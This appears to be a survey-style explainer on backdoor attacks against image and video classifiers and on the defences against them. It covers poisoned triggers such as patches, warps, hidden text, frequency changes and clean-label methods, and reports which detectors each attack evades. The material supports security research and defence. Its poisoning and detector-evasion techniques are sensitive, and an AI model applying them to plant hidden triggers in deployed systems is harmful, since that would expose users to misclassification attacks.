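# Stealthy backdoor attacks on image and video models

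## Backdoors, patch triggers and the ways defenders look for them

A backdoor attack plants a hidden rule in a machine-learning model before anyone uses it. The model handles ordinary inputs normally, but when an input contains the trigger, a change the attacker chose in advance, the model gives the output the attacker wants. The trigger might be a sticker on a road sign or a pair of glasses on a face. Most research concerns classifiers, neural networks that assign an image or video to one class from a fixed list. The attacker usually wants the classifier to assign every input with the trigger to a single target class. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) dates the first demonstrations on deep networks to 2017.

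A backdoor attacker must first tamper with the model or its training data, but can then choose any trigger and reuse it on any image. Adversarial examples, the better-known way to fool an image classifier, work on an unmodified model. The attacker computes a small change to one particular image and gives the model the altered version.

### BadNets

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave the field its standard example. The attacker copies some of the stop-sign photographs in a labelled set of road signs, pastes a yellow square the size of a Post-it note onto the sign in each copy, changes the label from "stop" to "speed limit", and adds the copies to the set. The square is a patch trigger, a small visible pattern at a fixed spot. This is a dirty-label attack because the poisoned copies carry the wrong label. Clean-label attacks, which leave every label correct, came later.

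Training then proceeds as usual. In the notation of Guo and colleagues, slightly simplified, it looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(f_\theta(x_i), y_i) + \sum_{j=1}^{m} L(f_\theta(\tilde{x}_j), t)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network and $L$ is the loss, which grows as a prediction departs from its label. The $n$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ are untouched examples, and the $m$ images $\tilde{x}_j$ carry the trigger and the target label $t$. The two sums are separate only for clarity, since the training program cannot distinguish the two kinds of example and just lowers the total. The easiest way to lower the second sum is to treat the patch as strong evidence for class $t$. A network with millions of weights can learn this and still classify unpatched signs correctly, which keeps the first sum low.

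Researchers measure a backdoor attack by clean accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on test inputs without a trigger, and by attack success rate, which is the share of triggered test inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. On MNIST, a dataset of small handwritten-digit images, Gu and colleagues used a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger and tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one. The error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without a backdoor. On triggered digits, the models failed to output the attacker's chosen digit at most 0.09% of the time. The road-sign detector backdoored with the yellow square classified 90.3% of stop signs bearing the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for the detector without a backdoor. The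 team also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Testing such a model on held-out data tells a buyer nothing about the backdoor, because none of the held-out images contains the trigger. Average accuracy can also hide a drop on one class of clean images. One of the road-sign detectors, whose trigger was a small picture of a bomb, read only 76.3% of clean speed-limit signs correctly, compared with 88.3% for the detector without a backdoor. A buyer with a backdoor-free model for comparison might have noticed the difference, but it would have looked like an ordinary weakness, and most buyers have no such model.

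Papers report how much data the attacker alters either as a share of the target class or as a share of the whole training set. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, added 250 poisoned images to one class of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. That is a poisoning rate of 5% within the target class but only about 0.5% of the whole set. The attack success rate ranged from 74% to 99.8%, depending on the classes and the trigger. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, compared the settings of earlier papers and found poisoning rates from 0.5% to 50%, and patches from a single pixel to a quarter of the image. They then trained more than 11,000 backdoored models and found that trigger size mattered more than the poisoning rate.

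### Two kinds of attacker

A data-poisoning attacker can alter some of the training data but does not train the model. The attacker could be someone who contributes to a crowdsourced dataset or labels it. The victim trains the model, so they have both the poisoned data and the finished model, though they may not know that anything is wrong with either.

A supply-chain attacker trains or edits the model before handing it to the victim, and so can change the loss and the training schedule or write weights by hand. Gu and colleagues first presented BadNets as this kind of attack, aimed at a user who rents a cloud service for training or downloads a ready-made model and adapts it to a new task. They took a backdoored detector for American road signs and retrained its last layers on clean Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user would. The new model classified 74.9% of clean signs and 61.6% of patched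 ones correctly. They then went back to the American model and multiplied by 20 the input weights of the neurons that reacted to the patch, which an attacker who can only add images to a dataset cannot do. After the same retraining, accuracy fell to 45.1% on patched signs and 68.3% on clean ones.

Attackers could have used this route in practice. The same team found 22 entries without a checksum in the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular repository of pre-trained models. A checksum lets a user confirm that a file has not been altered.

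The victim of a supply-chain attack normally never sees the poisoned images. *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors in DNNs, Without the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and colleagues, 2020) describes a typical case in which the user of a phone app, or the operator of an old industrial system, has the trained classifier and a modest set of clean images, too few to train a replacement. Without the training data, they cannot use a defence that searches it for poisoned images.

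### Defences that search the training data

The simplest defence is for a person to inspect the training data. This assumes that poisoned examples look wrong and that someone will look at them, but large collections get spot checks at best. A white square in the corner of every tenth photograph would probably stand out, but a trigger can also be an ordinary object. Xiang and colleagues put a tennis ball into a picture of a chihuahua and labelled the result "Abyssinian", a breed of cat. Nobody would question the photograph on its own, but anyone who also read the label would notice the mismatch.

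Spectral signatures, the method of Tran and colleagues, replace the human eye with the network's own internal representations, its feature space. A first attempt on raw pixels failed, because ordinary photographs of one class differ from each other far more than a patch makes them differ. Inside a trained network the picture changes. The patch is a reliable clue to the label, so training amplifies it, and the poisoned examples drift away from the clean ones that share their label. The defender trains on the suspect data and then takes one class at a time. For each example the network gives a feature vector $r_i$. The defender subtracts the class average $\bar{r}$, finds the direction $v$ in which the vectors vary most, and scores each example by

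$$\tau_i = ((r_i - \bar{r}) \cdot v)^2$$

The defender removes the examples with the highest scores and retrains the model from scratch. The number removed is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples the defender expects.

The method requires the two groups to be far enough apart. Suppose poisoned examples make up a share $\varepsilon$ of the class and neither group has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction. The score is then guaranteed to separate the groups if the squared distance between their averages is at least $6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$. This is a distance of about $11\sigma$ at 5% poison and $24\sigma$ at 1%, so the guarantee requires a larger separation when there is less poison. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the score may also separate groups that are closer together.

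In one CIFAR-10 run with "horse" as the target class, the filter removed all 250 poisoned images, and the attack success rate fell from 99.8% to 1.0%, compared with 0.8% for a network trained without poisoned images. In the worst of the reported cases, the filter missed 57 of the 250, but the rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%. Work on the method continues outside vision. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts it to models that process program code.

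Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, argue that a network gives a clean speed-limit sign and a patched stop sign the same label for different reasons, and that the difference should be visible in its last hidden layer. They compress that layer's outputs to a few dimensions and split each class into two clusters. Because the algorithm splits clean classes as well as poisoned ones, the defender has to judge which splits indicate poison. Clean classes tended to split into clusters of similar size. In a poisoned class, more than 99% of the poisoned samples ended up in a cluster apart from the legitimate data, so a small cluster is suspicious. A slower test is to retrain the model without the suspect cluster and then use it to classify that cluster. If the new model labels most of those "speed limits" as stop signs,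 the cluster was poisoned.

This slower test uses the wrong labels directly. The other checks depend on them less obviously, because they rely on the assumption that the patch must override the rest of the image.

### Defences that test the finished model

Neural Cleanse is the best-known form of trigger inversion, a search for the smallest input change that makes a model assign every input to one class. It needs the model and some clean images, but no training data from the attacker. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, reason that a clean model will classify images from every other class as, say, stop signs only if the images are changed a lot, while in a backdoored model a change no larger than the trigger is enough. They assume that the trigger is small and works on inputs from any class.

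The search has two unknowns, a pattern $\Delta$ of colours and a mask $m$ that determines, pixel by pixel, how far the pattern covers the image. For each class $y$ in turn, the defender minimises

$$L(f(A(x, m, \Delta)), y) + \lambda |m|$$

over a collection of clean images $x$, where $A$ pastes the pattern through the mask and $|m|$ adds up the mask values. The first term rewards patterns that force the model to answer $y$. The second penalises size, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. What comes out is one candidate trigger per class, with a size for each.

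An outlier test then decides whether one of the sizes is suspiciously small. Suppose the median size is 100 and the median absolute deviation is 10, meaning that half the classes lie within 10 of the median. One class has a candidate of size 30. Its distance from the median is 70, and its anomaly index is

$$\frac{70}{1.4826 \times 10} \approx 4.7$$

The constant 1.4826 converts the median absolute deviation into a standard deviation, assuming the sizes follow a bell curve. Wang and colleagues set the detection threshold at 2, and this class exceeds it, so it counts as backdoored. An attacker can do the same calculation and find that, with these numbers, a target class escapes detection if its smallest working trigger has a size above about 70.

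All six infected models in their experiments scored above 3, and all the clean ones scored below 2. The test was less accurate at identifying which class was infected. In a face recogniser with 1,283 identities, it flagged the infected one but also 23 clean ones. Defenders can also use a recovered trigger to weaken the backdoor. The team pasted the trigger onto correctly labelled images and trained for one more pass through that data, which lowered the attack success rate to 6.7% or less in every model.

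The method's limits follow from this assumption. On road signs of 32 by 32 pixels, white-square triggers larger than 14 by 14 pixels no longer stood out from the candidate triggers for clean classes. When more than eight of the 43 sign classes were infected, none looked unusual. Finding a trigger that works on only one source class requires searching every pair of classes, which is possible but multiplies a running time that was already 5.2 hours for the face recogniser.

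*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) works later still, on each input as it arrives. It blends the incoming image with other images and checks the model's predictions on the mixtures. When a clean handwritten 8 is blended with a 3 or a 5, the predictions vary, but an 8 with the attacker's square in the corner is still classified as the attacker's digit, whatever it is blended with. STRIP again assumes that the trigger overrides any other content.

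The score is an average of entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probabilities over the classes. For $N$ blended copies it is

$$H = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left( -\sum_{i} p_{n,i} \log_2 p_{n,i} \right)$$

where $p_{n,i}$ is the probability of class $i$ for copy $n$. Total confidence gives 0, and an even spread over ten classes gives about 3.3. Strictly, then, the formula measures how unsure the model is about each copy and does not compare the copies with one another, though a strong trigger makes the answers both confident and constant. The defender measures $H$ on clean images, sets the threshold so as to reject 1% of them, and flags whatever falls below. At that setting Gao and colleagues missed no triggered input on CIFAR-10 or on German road signs. On MNIST with a nine-pixel square they missed 1.85%. With ten blends per input, the check added about 6 milliseconds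 to a prediction that took 4.6.

The STRIP team also tried to break its own method by training a CIFAR-10 model whose trigger worked on seven classes, with 98.2% success, and mostly failed on ships and trucks. The entropy of triggered inputs still looked different from that of clean ones, but a defender without triggered samples would not know where to set the entropy threshold. The team counts such source-specific triggers as a problem that STRIP does not solve.

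The last of the classic defences tries to remove the backdoor without first finding it. Gu and colleagues had noticed that some neurons in their road-sign detectors responded only to the patch. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) built *Fine-Pruning* on the assumption that the backdoor sits in neurons that are idle on clean data. The defender runs clean images through the network, ranks the neurons of a late layer by average activity, and deletes them one by one, starting with the least active. The first deletions have no effect because those neurons are idle on triggered images too. As deletion continues, the attack success rate falls sharply while clean accuracy holds. The defender stops when clean accuracy starts to drop.

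With a permitted loss of 4% in clean accuracy, pruning cut the backdoor's success rate from 99% to 0% on a face recogniser, from 77% to 13% on a speech recogniser and from 98% to 35% on road signs. Liu and colleagues then built an attack that defeats pruning alone by packing the backdoor into the same neurons as the normal task. To counter it, they followed pruning with fine-tuning, which is brief further training on clean data. In the best cases this combination, called fine-pruning, brought the success rate to 0% with a 0.4% loss in clean accuracy. But when Wang and colleagues applied fine-pruning to their own road-sign model, its accuracy fell quickly, and one pass of clean training without pruning left BadNets backdoors with success rates above 93%.

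### Hidden from which check?

These defences check different places where an attack can be visible: the input, the label, the feature space and the parameter space (the model's weights). The original BadNets attack is visible in all four. The patch can be seen on the image, and the label doesn't match what the image shows. Poisoned examples form a separate cluster in feature space, and in the weights, a few neurons serve only to recognise the patch. Later attackers removed the first three signs by using triggers too faint to see, poisoned examples with correct labels, and training that pulls triggered and clean features together. Some defenders responded by examining the weights.

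A backdoor is therefore stealthy only with respect to a particular check. A reviewer who sees only the images won't notice anything wrong with the tennis ball next to the chihuahua, but one who also sees the labels will. Gao and colleagues laid a faint Hello Kitty picture over entire images. That trigger is far too large for a defence that looks for small ones, but STRIP separated the triggered inputs from the clean ones without an error. A source-specific trigger can be hard for STRIP to detect but possible to find with a pairwise Neural Cleanse search. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), concludes that many of the classic tools still work against a patch that the attacker reuses across images, but struggle when the trigger changes with each input or when the attacker has put the backdoor directly into the weights.

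### What changes with video

A video is a sequence of still images, or frames, commonly 25 or 30 per second. Video classifiers usually process a clip, a fixed number of sampled frames such as 32, rather than every frame. They often skip every other frame so that the clip covers more time. During training, the clip's starting point is usually random. At test time, many systems average their predictions over several clips.

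An attacker's trigger can be missed when the model receives only a short clip sampled from the video. For example, if a ten-second video has 300 frames and the clip consists of 32 frames taken at every second frame, the clip can start at 238 different points. A trigger in a single frame near the middle of the video is included for only 32 of those starting points, or about 13%.

Cropping also removes the edges of each frame. A typical system might shrink each frame to 340 by 256 pixels and then cut out a 224 by 224 square, at random positions in training and from the centre at test time. The centre crop discards 58 columns on either side, including any small patch in the corner. A patch that remains is in a different position relative to the edge of the network's input. Xiang and colleagues found with still images that if the patch was always in the same position in training, shifting it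 by a single row or column at test time badly weakened the attack. Training on random crops may make a network more tolerant of such shifts, but it doesn't help if the crop removes the patch.

Video networks also differ from image networks, which slide small two-dimensional filters across the picture. I3D, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2017, adds a third dimension to each filter so that it covers several consecutive frames and can respond to movement. Its starting weights are those of an ordinary image network, copied along the time axis. SlowFast, which Facebook's research laboratory introduced in 2019, runs two branches side by side. One uses few frames to capture appearance, and the other uses many frames and fewer filters to capture motion. Both networks mix a change to one frame with the neighbouring frames from the early layers onwards.

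Most experiments on video backdoors use two collections of short clips of human actions. UCF-101 has 13,320 YouTube videos in 101 classes, such as archery or playing the cello. HMDB-51 has roughly 6,800 videos in 51 classes, mostly from films. Both are small by the standards of image research. The usual training splits have about 94 videos per class in UCF-101 and 70 in HMDB-51, so an attacker who poisons 10% of one class alters about nine videos in UCF-101 or seven in HMDB-51.

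## Image triggers that people cannot see

A neural network processes an image as a grid of numbers, and it can learn to respond to changes in those numbers that are too small for a person to notice. Attackers soon used such changes in place of the visible patch.

### Faint patterns and hidden bits

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, mixed the trigger into the whole picture. If $x$ is the original image, $t$ a trigger image of the same size and $a$ the blend ratio, the poisoned image is

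$$x' = (1 - a)\,x + a\,t$$

Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 255 (full brightness). At $a = 0.1$, a pixel of 100 blended with a trigger pixel of 200 becomes $0.9 \times 100 + 0.1 \times 200 = 110$. A change that small is easy to miss in a single pixel, but a familiar shape can still show through. At $a = 0.2$, a Hello Kitty picture looked like a watermark on a face photograph, while a pattern of random pixels was hard to notice.

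In this data-poisoning attack, the attacker does not need to know the model or the rest of the training data. They blend a trigger into photographs, label them as the target person, and add them to a face recogniser's training set. The trigger only has to be faint in the training images, which someone might inspect, and it can be stronger in the attack itself. With 115 poisoned photographs blended at 0.2, a random pattern fooled the recogniser 97.4% of the time when blended at 0.5 in the test images, but only 53.7% of the time at 0.2. Accuracy on clean photographs was 97.82%, compared with 97.83% without poisoning. In another experiment, 57 photographs with a faint overlay of purple sunglasses were enough for a success rate above 90% when the test images showed the sunglasses at full strength, which anyone watching the camera would have seen.

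Li, Xue and colleagues (2019), in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization*, hid a text trigger in the pixel values. A computer stores each value as eight binary digits (bits), and flipping the last bit changes the value by only 1. For example, 142 (10001110) becomes 143 (10001111). Their trigger was the word "Apple" repeated 100 times, which takes up 4,000 bits. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 colour values, so the rest of the text goes into the second-lowest bits. Even then, no value changes by more than 3.

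Each of these triggers worked on one source class. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 96.6% of the time when the attacker poisoned and relabelled 4% of that class. German road signs needed 22% for a similar result. Shorter texts disturb the image less but are harder to learn. A network needed 300 passes through the data to learn a 200-character trigger and 11 to learn a 600-character one.

Hidden text is fragile. *Dispersed Pixel Perturbation-based Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger for Image Classifier Models* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) points out that a defender can disable it by overwriting the lowest digits with random values. This would not visibly change the pictures.

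### WaNet

In *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran (2021) bend the image slightly, as if it were printed on a rubber sheet and pulled gently in a few places, instead of adding anything to it. They reason that people are good at spotting something that doesn't belong in a picture but bad at noticing small geometric distortions, which networks detect easily.

The attacker starts by drawing a random arrow at each point of a coarse grid, four by four in the main experiments, and scales the arrows down until the distortion is barely visible. Interpolation fills in an arrow for every other pixel. The result is a warping field $M$, which gives for each position $p$ in the new image the place in the old image to take the colour from:

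$$x'(p) = x(p + M(p))$$

Because the field is smooth, neighbouring pixels move almost together and the objects in the picture stay whole. Most arrows end between two pixels, so the new value is a weighted average of their values. If an arrow points three tenths of the way from a pixel of 100 to a neighbour of 200, the new value is $0.7 \times 100 + 0.3 \times 200 = 130$. In plain sky, where neighbouring values are nearly equal, almost nothing changes. The attacker uses the same field for every image, in training and in the attack.

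Nguyen and Tran first trained networks in the usual way, warping some of the images and giving them the target label. Clean accuracy and attack success were both high, but the networks had learned traces that warping leaves in individual pixels rather than the warp itself, and Neural Cleanse exposed these traces. When the target class was "airplane", it produced a pattern of a few scattered dots that was enough to make the network put any image in that class. In a clean model, the smallest such pattern was much larger and shaped like an aeroplane.

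Nguyen and Tran used a training method they call noise mode to make the network learn the attacker's particular warp rather than pixel traces common to all warped images. In each round of training, about 10% of the images get the attacker's warp and the target label. Another 20% get the same warp with a random disturbance added, and keep their correct labels. The remaining 70% are unchanged. Because these traces appear with correct labels twice as often as with the target label, they are no longer a good clue to the target class.

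Noise mode also limits who can carry out WaNet, because the attacker has to alter nearly a third of the training inputs and set the proportions. Someone who slips a few files into a dataset cannot do this, so WaNet is a supply-chain attack.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Accuracy on randomly warped images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.52% | 99.86% | 98.20% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.15% | 99.55% | 93.55% |
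| German road signs | 98.97% | 98.78% | 98.01% |
| CelebA | 78.99% | 99.33% | 76.74% |

CelebA is a collection of celebrity faces, which the experiment sorted into eight classes by whether the person wore make-up, smiled and had an open mouth. The last column shows that other warps rarely set off the backdoor. The attacker's warp still worked when the team displayed images on a screen and photographed them with a phone. The model assigned 96% of the 50 warped images to the target class and classified 98% of the 50 clean ones correctly.

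Nguyen and Tran tested whether people notice the warp. They made a warped copy of each of 25 road-sign images, explained to 40 people how the attack works, and asked them which of the 50 images were genuine. The answers were wrong 28.0% of the time. For the older triggers in the study, including a patch, a blended image and a pattern of sinusoidal stripes, the error rate was at most 7.7%.

That is a large improvement, but "imperceptible" in the paper's title is an overstatement. Participants missed 38.6% of the warped images, whereas guessing would have missed half. Slightly curved edges and round signs that were not quite round gave some images away. The participants knew what to look for, though, so a reviewer who has never heard of warping would probably do worse.

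The automated defences did worse against WaNet than the participants. Neural Cleanse gave all four backdoored models a score below its detection threshold of 2, and on MNIST and CIFAR-10 the backdoored models scored lower than clean ones. Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern that acts as a trigger when pasted onto images, and no such pattern reproduces a warp. STRIP relies on a trigger keeping its effect when the defender blends the input with other pictures, but blending destroys the warp, so triggered inputs looked like clean ones. Fine-pruning also failed, because it never weakened the backdoor before it reduced clean accuracy. These tests date from 2021, and later defences have detected WaNet by examining the model's features or weights.

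### A different trigger for every image

The blended pattern, the hidden text and the warp are each the same in every poisoned image. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, argue that most defences implicitly depend on this. Neural Cleanse searches for a single change that works on all inputs, and no such change exists if each image has its own trigger.

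Attackers can make such triggers with steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside a file. A network called an encoder takes an image and a short text, such as the name of the target class, and adds faint noise that encodes the text. A second network, the decoder, extracts the text from the altered image. The attacker trains the two together until the decoder can recover the text and the image changes very little. The encoder fits the noise to each image, so no two images get the same pattern. The victim never receives either network, but their classifier learns to link the hidden text to the target label during normal training.

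Unlike WaNet, this attack only requires poisoning data. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the team poisoned and relabelled 10% of the whole training set. The attack success rate was 99.5%, and clean accuracy was 85.5%, compared with 85.8% without poisoning. Poisoning 2% was enough for a success rate above 95%. An encoder trained on faces worked almost as well on ImageNet, so the attacker doesn't need the victim's images to build an encoder.

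Li and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on a model with a visible patch and recovered something close to the real square, but on their own model it returned a meaningless pattern. STRIP's entropy scores were higher for their triggered images than for patched or blended ones, which makes their images harder to flag. The attack also weakened the assumption behind fine-pruning, that a few idle neurons hold the backdoor. Pruning 20% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer cut the success rate of a blended patch to below 10% but left theirs above 95%. Their explanation is that a network can recognise a simple fixed pattern with a few dedicated neurons but needs more of them for a pattern that changes.

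How specific each trigger is to its image depends on the dataset. When noise made for one test image was added to another, the attack's success rate on ImageNet dropped to 23.3%, as expected if the noise only works on its own image. On a dataset of celebrity faces it stayed at 98.1%, perhaps because aligned face photographs are so similar. Someone defending a face recogniser could therefore still look for one shared pattern, but it would cover the whole image, so a search for small patches might miss it.

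### Triggers in the frequency components

Neural Cleanse also assumes that the trigger is small. FTrojan, the attack that Wang, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain*, introduced, breaks this assumption without any control over training. (They are a different team from the one behind Neural Cleanse.)

The FTrojan attack hides its trigger in the wave patterns that add up to form an image. JPEG compression breaks images into the same kind of patterns. Low-frequency waves produce broad, gradual shading, and high-frequency waves produce fine detail that changes from one pixel to the next. Strengthening a single wave changes pixels all over the image by a tiny amount. FTrojan strengthens one medium-frequency and one high-frequency wave. It changes the colour information because the eye is less sensitive to colour than to brightness.

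With 5% of the training set poisoned and relabelled, the attack success rate was 99.97% on CIFAR-10 and 99.25% on German road signs. Clean accuracy fell by about one percentage point on CIFAR-10 and about half a point on road signs. The backdoored models had Neural Cleanse scores of 1.85 and 1.62, below the threshold of 2 but above the clean models' 1.25 and 1.33, so the backdoor left some trace.

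STRIP failed to detect 77.4% of the triggered images on CIFAR-10 and 98.0% on road signs. Wang and colleagues explain that STRIP lays another picture over the input, which changes its frequency content so much that the network no longer responds to the trigger.

Fine detail is also easy to smooth away, and the team tested this defence by filtering the training images. A Wiener filter, a standard tool for removing noise, cut the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 to 9.2%, but clean accuracy fell from 87.1% to 70.2%. They conclude that filtering reduces accuracy too much. In their tests, though, a more sophisticated filter, BM3D, brought the success rate below 20% on the same dataset and lowered accuracy by about five points, which some defenders might accept.

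### How researchers measure invisibility

Studies with human participants are slow, so most papers rely on formulas that compare the poisoned image with the original. The simplest is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which depends on the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences between corresponding pixels:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

PSNR is measured in decibels (dB), and a higher value means the two images are more alike. If every pixel value changes by 10, such as from 100 to 110, the mean squared error is 100 and the PSNR is about 28 dB. If every pixel value changes by 1, the PSNR is about 48 dB.

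The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the two images block by block. For each block it multiplies three scores for how well the average brightness, the contrast and the pattern of light and dark agree, then averages the results over all blocks. Identical images score 1. When a block's average brightness rises from 100 to 110, the brightness score is still about 0.995, so a small, even change in brightness barely lowers the SSIM. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) is meant to imitate human judgement. It feeds both images to a network trained on photographs and measures the distance between the features the network computes. Identical images score 0.

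By these measures, the new triggers are far fainter than patches. On CIFAR-10, FTrojan has a PSNR of 40.9 and an SSIM of 0.995, compared with 23.8 and 0.941 for a white 4-by-4-pixel square. The hidden text has an LPIPS of 0.00014, compared with 0.0238 for a four-pixel patch.

The measures do not always agree with each other or with what people see. On ImageNet photographs, FTrojan's PSNR is still 37.7 decibels, but its SSIM is only 0.727. Li and colleagues reported a PSNR of 27.2 decibels for their sample-specific noise and 45.8 for a square blended into the corner at 10% strength. The square scores much better, yet they describe it as "still quite obvious", especially on a dark background. Its PSNR is high because it covers less than 1% of the image and PSNR averages its effect over the whole image.

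A good score also doesn't indicate whether a defender can detect the attack inside the model, because all three formulas compare only two images and don't use the backdoored model. A tiny change in the pixels can become large in feature space, where defenders using spectral signatures look for it. The formulas also require the clean original, which a reviewer of the training data doesn't have.

A detector can sometimes find a trigger that people cannot see by examining the image alone. Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, trained a detector on the frequency components of clean images and of images they had altered with random blocks, noise, shadows and blends, without using any real attacks. On CIFAR-10, it flagged 96.3% of blended images and 99.99% of images with a noise trigger designed to be invisible. The same kind of detector working on raw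 pixels caught 30.9% and 56.5%. On road signs, the CIFAR-10 detector still caught nearly all the triggers, but the paper's accuracy figures imply that it also flagged about 63% of the clean signs. Further training on a few samples corrected this for most triggers.

Zeng and colleagues did not test WaNet or FTrojan. *A Dual Stealthy Backdoor* (2023) reports that FTrojan's trigger is visible in the frequency domain, as expected from how it works. But when FTrojan's designers ran three standard outlier detectors on the frequency components, only 5% to 6% of the images ranked most suspicious were poisoned. That is hardly better than picking at random, since 5% of the whole set was poisoned.

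### The labels are still wrong

Most of these attacks still give their poisoned images the wrong label, so a person who misses the trigger on a stop sign may still notice that the image is labeled "speed limit". Guo and colleagues consider such errors easy to spot in most cases, unless there are very few of them. The wrong labels matter a great deal for blending, sample-specific noise and FTrojan when the attacker can only poison data. They don't matter for WaNet, because its victim never sees the training images.

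Wang and colleagues also tried FTrojan with correct labels. They first altered the images with the technique used for adversarial examples, then added a stronger trigger. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 97.7%, and clean accuracy fell from 87.1% to 84.9%, about twice the drop of the mislabelled version.

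## Poisoned images with correct labels

A reviewer can spot a dog labelled "cat" without seeing the trigger, and even a crude classifier can help find such images. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted CIFAR-10 images and ran it on a training set of 50,000, in which 100 images carried a patch and a wrong label. They looked at the 300 images whose labels the classifier rated least probable. About 20 of these were poisoned, whereas a random 300 would usually contain one or none.

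Sometimes the attacker cannot change the labels. In active learning, for example, a program picks the images whose predicted labels are least certain from an unlabelled pool, and people label them. Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, poisoned 0.5% to 1% of such a pool and reached attack success rates of up to 94%. Their attacker could also read the model's weights, which made it easier to create images that the program would pick.

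### Why correct labels make the attack harder

The obvious clean-label attack, putting the patch on pictures that already belong to the target class, hardly works. When Turner and colleagues patched 25% of the target class in CIFAR-10, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes. With wrong labels, 75 patched images (0.15% of the whole training set) were enough for a very effective attack.

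When a patched dog is labelled "cat", only the patch can explain the label, but the network can predict the label of a correctly labelled patched cat from the cat itself. If the network already gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, the usual loss is $-\ln 0.99$, or about 0.01, compared with about 1.6 at a probability of 0.2. Training changes the weights mainly in response to examples with a high loss, so the network learns almost nothing about the trigger from a picture it already classifies easily.

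### The label-consistent attack

Turner and colleagues therefore made the original content harder to learn before adding the trigger. Their first method uses a generative adversarial network, a model $G$ that turns a list of numbers into an image. Similar lists give similar images. The attacker finds a list $z_1$ that reproduces a picture from the target class and a list $z_2$ for a picture from another class, then moves a fraction $\tau$ of the way between them:

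$$x' = G((1-\tau)\,z_1 + \tau z_2)$$

At $\tau = 0.2$, an image interpolated a fifth of the way from a frog to a horse still looks like a frog, though a blurry one.

The second method borrows the technique behind adversarial examples. Using a separate, already trained classifier $f$, the attacker looks for the small change that most increases the loss on the correct label $y$:

$$x' = \underset{\|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon}{\arg\max}\; L(f(x'), y)$$

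The limit $\varepsilon$ on the straight-line distance between the two images was 300. A change of that size, spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, alters each value by about 5. The team found that every image they inspected at this setting still matched its label.

With 75 such images, 1.5% of the target class, the second method passed a 50% success rate for half of the classes, but the patch was still fully visible. A faint version that changed pixel values by only 16 required about 300 images, which is 6% of the class and 0.6% of the whole set. Showing the full-strength patch at test time then raised the success rate to nearly 100% in every case where the faint one had exceeded 20%. Clean accuracy did not visibly change unless the team poisoned the entire class, in which case the network relied completely on the patch and misclassified every clean image of the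 class.

Random cropping and flipping, which are routine in training, stopped the attack when the patch was in one corner. Copying the patch into all four corners restored the attack and made it stronger, perhaps because the extra variation made the pictures harder to learn.

The adversarial changes worked better than the blurry interpolations. Turner and colleagues suggest that a blurred image contains so little information that the network needs only a weak link between patch and label to classify it, and that the clear content of a real test image then outweighs this link. They tested this by adding random noise to the poisoned images. A little noise helped the attack, but a lot made it fail. They also tracked the loss on 300 poisoned car images during training. With the patch, the loss was as low as on clean images. Without it, the loss stayed high, so the network was recognising these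 cars by the patch.

In the main experiments, the attacker knew what type of network the victim used and had images from every class. The attack was weaker but still worked when the attacker used a different network and dataset. It largely fails on video.

### SIG, a sine wave over part of the class

Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, had taken a simpler route earlier that year. Their attack, now known as SIG, leaves the content alone and adds the same faint stripes to many images of the target class. For the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ of an image that is $m$ columns wide, the added value is

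$$v(i,j) = \Delta \sin\left(\frac{2\pi j f}{m}\right)$$

Here $f$ is the number of waves across the image and $\Delta$ is their strength. The right-hand side doesn't depend on the row, so the stripes run vertically. With the values used on German road signs, $f = 6$ and $\Delta = 20$, a uniform grey area of brightness 100 varies between 80 and 120. Barni and colleagues call the result "almost" invisible. The attacker needs no knowledge of the network and no images from other classes.

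The attack's drawback is that it needs many altered images. In the road-sign experiment, 20% of the target class was altered, roughly 200 images. With a speed-limit sign as the target, the attack succeeded 73% to 83% of the time, depending on how strong the stripes were at test time. With a danger sign, the success rate ranged from 26% to 78%. These averages cover only the seven source classes on which the attack worked best, so the rate over all classes would be lower.

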